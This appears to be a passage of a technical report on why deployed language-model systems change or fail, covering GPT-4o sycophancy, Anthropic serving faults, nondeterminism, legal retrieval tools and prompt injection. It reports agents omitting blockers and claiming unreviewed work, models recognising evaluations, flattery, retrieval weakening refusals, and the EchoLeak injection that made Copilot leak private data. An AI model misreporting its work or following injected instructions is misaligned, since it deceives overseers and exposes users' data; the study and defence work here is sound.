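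Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal rates a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals rates the flattering answer 1.2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer 0.8 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has named only one new reward signal and says only that the changes "may have played a part", so the real mechanism could be more complicated.

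OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts before release, generally had good results, including on behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users on the new version with users on the old one, people seemed to like the update. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published model guidelines discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

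The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If people reward flattery in the moment, their ratings bias both the training and the test in its favor. OpenAI wrote in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

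The only warning came from staff who try out each new model by hand. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

That is clearly right in hindsight, but the decision was harder than it sounds. OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped every release on a vague impression would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested the impression. For example, testers could have asked the old and new versions to assess the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's, and measured how much more favourably each version assessed it as the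 user's. A few hundred such pairs would probably have exposed the shift, which became obvious within days of release. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and will let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

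On 5 August, routing software began sending some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. These servers gave worse answers, and at first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

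The routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered one request was likely to receive the follow-ups. If the software had picked a server independently for each request, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have put at least one misrouted message in about a third of 50-message conversations, and usually only one. Sticky routing concentrated the misrouted messages in fewer conversations and made those consistently poor. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while other users noticed nothing. A simple alarm that counted requests too short to belong on a long-context server might have caught the fault early.

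The corrupted output began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on 2 September. Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests are easy to run and need no human judge, but they would miss a misplaced bracket in code, which a tester has to run the code to catch.

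The compiler fault was harder to find. When Claude writes a token, the serving code usually discards very unlikely candidates and picks at random among the rest. It first has to find the most likely ones, which is slow because each chip holds only part of the model. Anthropic therefore used a faster method, approximate top-k, which should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. (*Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of token, and at zero the code should always choose the most probable one.) They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to 32 bits. Different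 steps could then rank different tokens highest. On 26 August 2025, engineers released code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler fault that sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results.

Suppose the refund assistant has written "You can return faulty goods at any". The next token should almost certainly be "time". If the serving code drops that token, it picks from the remaining tokens, perhaps "store", and the customer reads a fluent sentence about a policy that doesn't exist.

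This fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The code that reproduced it on TPUs gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so a unit test on a developer's laptop would have passed. A useful test would compare the approximate method with an exact one on the production chips, across the batch sizes that occur in live traffic. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It also switched to exact top-k, which by then was only slightly slower.

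Anthropic's normal process included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and early release to small groups. It missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can correct an odd token a few steps later and still pass a benchmark. Benchmark scores also vary by chance and, as with Claude Code's idle sessions, an average can hide a fault that affects only a small share of requests. An evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty routing. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its "true production systems", which suggests that they had mostly run elsewhere.

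Users' complaints prompted the investigation, but they were hard to interpret. Symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. The Claude Code regressions of 2026 caused similar confusion, but Anthropic found that they had not affected the API. In 2025 the API was at fault, so a developer's product could get worse even if its prompts and harness had not changed.

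### Why the same input can give different outputs

A developer who suspects a serving fault might send one prompt twice at temperature zero and compare the answers. The answers often differ even when nothing is broken, although they should match if the code always takes the most probable token.

Computers hold a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A common explanation for varying outputs is that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results in that order.

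Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this isn't the main cause. A GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations behind a model's next token are normally repeatable in this sense.

According to the article, the main cause is that the batch size varies. With many requests in a batch, the server can give each core whole sums to compute. With only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. One customer's prompt might share a batch with two others at night and with fifty at noon. The number of requests can change the rounding, but the other customers' text does not get into the answer. The way the software divides a long conversation for processing can also change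 the rounding.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. That token then becomes part of the context for the next one, so the rest of the text can differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab measured this by giving an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers substituted operations that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

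The experiment used one prompt on one model, and both birthplaces are correct, so it shows variation rather than harm. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also affect accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

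Making outputs repeatable slows a model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short responses in 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with its improved repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the method built into SGLang, a program for serving models. SGLang also lets the user fix the random seed, which makes a run repeatable even above temperature zero. This would help engineers replay an agent's failure, but a repeatable system can still give the same wrong answer every time. Customers of hosted models usually cannot choose such a mode, so even at temperature zero they need to repeat their tests and analyze the results statistically.

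### What a customer can fix

ChatGPT's users had no fixed version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year, and it did not announce the April one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Many API providers, by contrast, let developers request a particular version instead of a name that always points to the latest. The shop can then test new weights before the refund assistant uses them.

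Specifying an exact model version does not prevent changes to the system that serves it. For example, a developer who had specified an exact version of Sonnet 4 could still have had requests misrouted in August 2025.

| What can change | Does fixing the version prevent it? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind a general name | Yes, until the provider retires the version | Test the next version before switching |
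| The provider's system prompt in its own chat product | No | Use the API with a system prompt of its own |
| Routing, server settings, compilers and token selection | No | Run the same tests every day, and record the time and platform of each request |
| Batch size and other causes of rounding differences | No | Repeat each test, or run an open model in a repeatable mode |
| Platform that serves the model | No | Choose one deliberately and retest after moving |

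Exposure to the 2025 faults varied widely by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic says neither the corrupted output nor the compiler fault affected third-party platforms.

Keeping the model version fixed also makes faults easier to locate. If the shop's daily test results get worse while the version, prompts and harness stay the same, the shop can rule out new weights and suspect the serving system or chance.

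*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when to accept an update. A company writes down what its application requires, groups its tests by type of risk, and holds an update for review if any group misses its threshold. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON (a strict format that other programs read) every time, and commit no security violations. Separate thresholds are useful because a new model can be better on average and still fail at something the old one did reliably.

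They tried this on a small scale with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand in Claude's web interface. Database and authentication functions were stable, but tasks with structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change could break a program that expects the usual format, even if the content is sound.

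A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, with no new model version. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation as the silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure that Chishti and colleagues suggest. If Sonnet 4 always had a 20% chance of failing the encoding test, then with five runs a day, a clean first day followed by at least one failure the next would occur about 22% of the time. Testing 25 prompts made such a coincidence more likely.

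The web interface also doesn't show the exact model version or let users control settings such as temperature, so the cause cannot be identified. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose thresholds by intuition and that some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Their trial is a reasonable argument for testing each type of risk separately, but weak evidence that Anthropic changed anything overnight.

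### GPT-6.2 and the instructions in Codex

Before the shop adopts new weights, it should test them with the prompt it will use, because the prompt can change how the model behaves. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the subject in a section called "Blocker Deception".

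Agents from other developers have similar problems. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Changing the harness to let agents delegate work to other agents increased coverage but did not fix the reports.

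The Codex result applies to GPT-6.2 together with those instructions. A company that calls the same model from its own harness doesn't get the instructions. It can write similar ones, but other lines in its prompt may counteract them. For example, a limit on the length of final messages, like the one in Claude Code, could lead the model to leave out this kind of detail.

Such test results also may not carry over fully to real use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more faithfully when it detects a test, the instructions may look more effective than they are.

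The shop could test for omissions by making the order database unreachable and checking whether the assistant's reply mentions the failure. Running this test repeatedly on the old and new models, each with and without the instruction, would show whether the new model needs the instruction and whether the instruction works. The harness receives an error whenever a lookup fails, so the shop can also use a few lines of code to add a notice to the reply, whatever the model writes.

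## Retrieved documents: errors in legal research tools and unsafe answers from safe sources

When a database lookup fails, the harness receives an error that code can handle. A document search rarely returns an error. It returns the closest passages it has, whether or not they answer the question, and the model may write a fluent answer from the wrong text. Legal research is a good field for studying this problem because lawyers can check answers against published laws and rulings, and the companies that sell them AI research tools made claims specific enough to test.

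### A test of three legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, the two dominant US legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), released RAG tools that answer lawyers' questions from the publishers' databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations (invented or false statements) "to nearly zero".

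Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools, and to GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation; 70 were about differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law; 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false premise.

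The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer *correct* if it was factually right and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question, and *incorrect* if it contained any false statement. A correct answer was *grounded* if its key claims cited legal documents that supported them and applied to the question, *misgrounded* if a cited source did not support the claim or did not apply, and *ungrounded* if its key claims had no citation. Answers that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate, incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinated, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

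| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because so many of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw.

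Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If errors occurred independently and evenly through the text, Lexis+ AI's 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. On that rough assumption, length explains a little under half of the gap.

Grading legal answers takes judgement. When a fourth evaluator independently labelled 48 answers, the labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but it makes differences of a few points between tools hard to interpret.

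### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, left out Westlaw's main research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the researchers had asked Thomson Reuters for access three times without success. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's practice guides and similar material. Thomson Reuters objected that the product was not intended for this use. The objection was fair, especially since the "nearly zero" remark was about the tool the researchers had not tested. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and its main tool hallucinated on a larger share of the questions than Ask Practical Law AI had.

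LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that a version released in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems. It also said "linked" meant that a user could open the cited document. That promise is much easier to keep than the advertisement suggests. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation ruling, under every answer.

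Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote for Thomson Reuters that internal tests had shown an accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real-world questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study by Magesh and colleagues included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions do not measure the error rate in everyday use. They chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research help with these, and because the vendors had advertised no limits on the difficulty of questions their tools could handle.

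Differences in scoring may explain some of the remaining gap. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) rates a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as low-risk, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice the error. Under the study's definitions, the same answer is a hallucination. So 90% and 42% could both have been measured honestly, on different questions and under different rules. Buyers cannot tell which figure better reflects their own use without seeing Thomson Reuters' questions and grades.

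Dahn also concedes that retrieval does not eliminate errors and that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate fell to 1%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The closest later comparison is Vals AI's October 2025 report, *VLAIR*. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had produced them. Three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without AI got 69%. The specialised tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on citing valid sources, so a legal database mainly improved the citations.

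These scores look much better than those of 2024, but we can't tell from them how much any tool improved, because Vals tested different products and gave partial credit. Its questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed one common cause of error. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, average scores were 14 points lower.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then kept its results private. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores probably overstate how well the field performs.

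The rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models either, according to a comparison cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That growth reflects wider use and closer scrutiny as well as errors, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots. But at least two cases from 2026 involved Westlaw tools. In April, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that cited real authorities, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A lawyer's staff had prepared the brief with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. In October,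 according to *Commit or Abstain?*, the author of filings in another federal case conceded that some of their legal claims came from a Westlaw AI tool and had not been checked.

Two cases can't show how often such errors occur, but they do show that false claims attached to real sources, which Magesh and colleagues considered the most dangerous kind of error, still reach courts. Dahn's safeguard of having a lawyer read the sources works only when the lawyer does so.

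### Which stage failed

Developers cannot tell from an overall error rate what to repair. Magesh and colleagues inferred likely causes of hallucinations from the documents each tool had retrieved, though they could not see the exact passages its model received. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. The causes overlap, and the Lexis+ AI percentages rest on only about 34 answers. Still, LexisNexis would probably have gained more from improving search, and Westlaw from improving how its model reasoned about its sources.

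The earliest possible failure is that the collection lacks the needed document. Ask Practical Law AI had practice guides but no direct access to cases and statutes, which explains many of its incomplete answers. Even when the collection contains the document, search can miss it. For example, Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, a similar-looking but legally unrelated term.

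Search may also find the right passage, but the ranking step then places it below the cut-off, as in the headphone example. From outside, this looks the same as a search failure. The two need different repairs, and developers can tell them apart by checking the full list of candidates.

Even when the right passage is in its context, the model can misinterpret it. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant. Finally, a correct answer can cite the wrong source. Magesh and colleagues give the invented example of a correct statement about same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

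An attempt to fix citations can also make errors harder to notice. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case flagged as overruled. If so, it removed the citation that could have warned readers that the rule was no longer valid.

Each stage needs its own measure. For search and ranking, a common one is *recall at k*:

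recall at k = relevant passages among the first k results / all relevant passages

The headphone question has two relevant passages, the 14-day limit and the exception for faulty goods. If only the limit appears in the first five results, recall at 5 is 0.5. Some developers instead report *hit at k*, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage among the first k results. The search that led to the wrong refusal counts as a hit by that measure because it returned the 14-day limit.

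*Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim they are attached to. To measure either one, a person or a second model must judge whether a text supports a claim.

Suppose search puts the right passage in the context for 90% of questions, and the model uses it correctly in 90% of those cases:

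0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

If one team reports 90% success for search and another reports 90% for the model, the combined system can still fail on almost one question in five. Out of 1,000 questions, search fails on 100, the model misuses the passage on 90 of the remaining 900, and 810 succeed.

This calculation assumes that each question needs only one passage, that the passage is current and applicable, and that the model never answers correctly without it. If a question needs two passages and search finds each one 90% of the time, independently, the success rate falls to about 73%. If each question needs only one passage but the model answers 30 of the 100 missed questions correctly from its training, the rate rises to 84%, though no retrieved source supports those 30 answers.

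It also assumes that the model's 90% was measured on contexts that the real search produced. Developers often measure it on hand-picked passages instead. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five small open models harmless questions. With the answer available in the context, the models got 82% to 92% right. In a mixed setting, which added distracting documents and limited the useful evidence, they got 20% to 33%. Some of that drop may come from the thinner evidence, but multiplying a search rate by the higher figures would badly overstate how well such a system works.

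### Faithful answers that are wrong

Faithfulness compares an answer with the retrieved text, so it cannot reveal that the text was the wrong one to use.

A retrieved source may be outdated. In a trial question before the main study, Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the standard courts use to judge abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court had discarded that standard in 2022. The case it cited was real and no court had overturned it, but it described the older ruling that had set the standard, so checking the cited case's status would not have caught the error.

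It may be inapplicable. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about deadlines in tax court.

Retrieved sources may also contradict each other. Asked about employers who retaliate against staff for taking medical leave, Lexis+ AI answered that a federal appeals court had not settled the legal standard. It cited a recent ruling alongside older lower-court decisions that disagreed, and treated them all as equally authoritative. The recent ruling was binding, so it settled the question.

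*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should ask whether an authority supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and given the source's status. The refund assistant needs the same information in simpler form. If each policy chunk carries its start date, end date and country, code can exclude inapplicable chunks before the search begins. This filtering cannot resolve an unnoticed contradiction between two current policies.

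Because documents determine the answers, changing them calls for regression tests even when the code stays the same. Suppose the shop adds a notice about holiday returns. Its wording resembles many customers' questions, so it ranks fifth in the search results and pushes the exception for faulty goods to sixth, just below the cut-off. The exception and the software are unchanged, but the assistant again tells the headphone customer that it is too late.

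After each indexing job, the shop could rerun a fixed set of questions and check that the expected passages still appear among the first k results. It should also check that withdrawn policies no longer appear and that answers have changed where they should.

The expected answers in a test need updating too. Ask Practical Law AI said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas. Magesh and colleagues marked this wrong because the federal appeals court there had held in 2023 that such a ban was unconstitutional, and the article the tool cited said so. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so a regression test written in April 2024 would have rejected the right answer by July.

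The outdated-law errors arose because the law had changed since the documents were written. The vendors' internal tests had been favourable, and outside researchers found the errors by asking about overturned cases and recent developments. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were well placed to run such tests themselves because both have services that flag overruled cases. Whenever a case is flagged, they could write a test question whose old answer depended on it.

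### Safe documents and unsafe answers

The failures described so far come from missing, misread or unsuitable text. Retrieval can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the documents are harmless and nobody wrote them to redirect the system.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question three times: without documents, with instructions to use only the five paragraphs retrieved for it, and with instructions to use both those paragraphs and its own knowledge. The paragraphs came from a keyword search of English Wikipedia, which had been divided into about 20 million pieces. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

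Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge made little difference.

An and colleagues then used two models to check the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for some of the models.

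| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The figures are consistent. For Llama-3-8B, weighting the unsafe-answer rates for safe document sets (7.9%) and unsafe sets (31.5%) by how often each occurred gives an overall rate of 9.2%. Unsafe answers were much more likely after unsafe documents, but those documents were so rare that about 82% of the model's unsafe answers followed safe ones.

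An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as using a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training covers mostly direct questions. When asked to synthesise an answer from sources, the model may treat the topic as acceptable and, once it has started to answer, draw on everything it learned in training. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

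This explanation is plausible but unproven. The conditions differed in both their instructions and their documents, so some of the effect may come from telling the model to answer from sources. The 16 risk categories used to define "unsafe" also include both malware and unauthorised legal advice, and legal research tools exist to help with legal advice.

Gemma-7B's apparent improvement is misleading because the model refused 22% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the retrieved text. A model that often fails to find answers will also fail to find harmful ones, so a drop in unsafe answers can mean that the system has become less useful. Safety tests should therefore include harmless questions.

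Indira Saravanan and Fraser repeated part of this work in September 2026 with more control over the documents. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and random harmless documents. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judging models flagged it.

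Every model was least safe when the answer was in its context. With documents that were only on topic, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and only Qwen-2.5's was clearly higher. For example, Qwen-2.5 refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but with on-topic documents it wrote that they lacked the information and then supplied a method anyway. Random documents led to the safest answers, partly because the models responded that they had no relevant information, so longer input alone does not seem to explain the increase in unsafe answers.

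This supports a narrower conclusion than the 2025 title suggests. Harmless documents can weaken refusals in some models but not all, and testing a model without retrieval does not reveal whether it is affected. One possible reason for the difference is that An and colleagues' safe paragraphs contained more usable facts than the later study's on-topic paragraphs, which the researchers selected to exclude the answer. The later experiment used one run and models of at most 14 billion parameters, several of them from 2024. The researchers avoided commercial models because the questions would violate the providers' terms. Given these limits, the experiment does not show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

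A company can find out whether its full pipeline gives more unsafe answers than the model alone by running the same harmful questions through both, with its real documents and instructions in the pipeline.

### A release check and the faults planted to test it

Companies can run many of these measurements automatically before each release. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a system that runs a fixed set of cases, stores traces and blocks a release if the results miss their thresholds. For RAG, it measures hit at k, faithfulness, cost and response time, and combines them into one score:

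R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each mᵢ is a measurement scaled from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. Maiorano provides three sets of weights, for operators who care most about cost, risk or speed. Policy violations, such as asking a customer for a password, block the release whatever the score.

Keeping the measures separate is useful because they can move in opposite directions. In one trial on 80 scientific claims, adding a ranking step to a keyword search lowered hit at 5 from 0.850 to 0.812 but raised faithfulness from 0.479 to 0.525. The drop in hit at 5 amounts to three claims, so chance could explain it. Even so, two developers who each tracked a different one of these measures could disagree about whether the ranking step helped.

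The score can rise when a measurement is missing, because the sums include only the measurements that are present. If faithfulness is 0.4 and the other three RAG measures are 0.9, the score using the weights for risk is 0.73. If the program that measures faithfulness crashes, the score rises to 0.90. Maiorano's system lists missing measurements beside the score, and answer relevance was missing from every run. It would be safer to block the release whenever a required measurement is missing.

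To test the release check, Maiorano damaged the prompts of an application that sorts support tickets. One altered version changed how the application routed tickets, and another removed key safety rules. In tests on 60 tickets from each of two collections, removing the rules lowered the share of tickets that passed the policy checks by 97 percentage points in one collection and 93 in the other. The release check rejected the change.

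A handful of tickets would have revealed a fault that breaks nearly every case. Neither fault involved the documents or the search, so the experiment shows that the check can stop a badly damaged prompt, but not that it would stop a release with a damaged index.

Planting faults in retrieval would take little extra work. The table gives the effects to expect if the rest of the system works normally.

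| Planted fault | Recall at k | Faithfulness | Citation accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document with the answer from the index | Falls | Holds if the model admits the gap | Holds if the model admits the gap | Fall |
| Move the right passage just below the cut-off | Falls | Holds if the model admits the gap | Holds if the model admits the gap | Fall |
| Add an expired policy that ranks above the current one | Holds if both fit within k | Holds | Holds | Fall |
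| Swap the citations of two claims | Holds | Holds | Falls | Hold |
| Remove the instruction to answer only from the documents | Holds | Probably falls | May fall | May hold |

The expired policy is probably the most useful fault to plant. It can leave all three stage measures unchanged, so the release check will catch it only if its test set contains the answer that is correct on the day of the test.

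## Documents treated as instructions: EchoLeak and designs that separate data from decisions

Prompt injection is usually deliberate, whereas an expired policy misleads a system by accident. An attacker can type instructions into the system directly, or inject them indirectly by leaving them in an email, web page or shared file that the system later reads for someone else. Indirect injection is the greater worry for a company that connects a model to its documents, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

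Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because instructions and documents reach them in one stream of text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. No equally reliable method makes a model follow the instructions in one part of its context and ignore those in another.

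### How an outside email could expose private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the security company Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft that such an email could make Copilot leak private data to an outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, and disclosed it on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

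*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. The attack required the employee only to ask Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, not to open the email or click a link.

| Part | What it normally does | What it did in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Delivers messages from outside | Delivered a message containing instructions |
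| Retrieval | Finds text related to the employee's question | Put the message in the same context as internal documents |
| Model | Follows instructions in its context | Followed the outsider's instructions and put private data in its answer |
| Access rights | Let Copilot read what the employee may read | Let it read the private data |
| Browser | Loads images in the answer from approved addresses | Sent the data to an approved Microsoft service, which passed it on to an outside server |

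These five parts worked as usual, but two of Copilot's defences failed. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, reports that a classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email, and a filter meant to remove outside links from answers missed the link. The browser's list of approved addresses worked as written, but it relied on approved services not forwarding data elsewhere.

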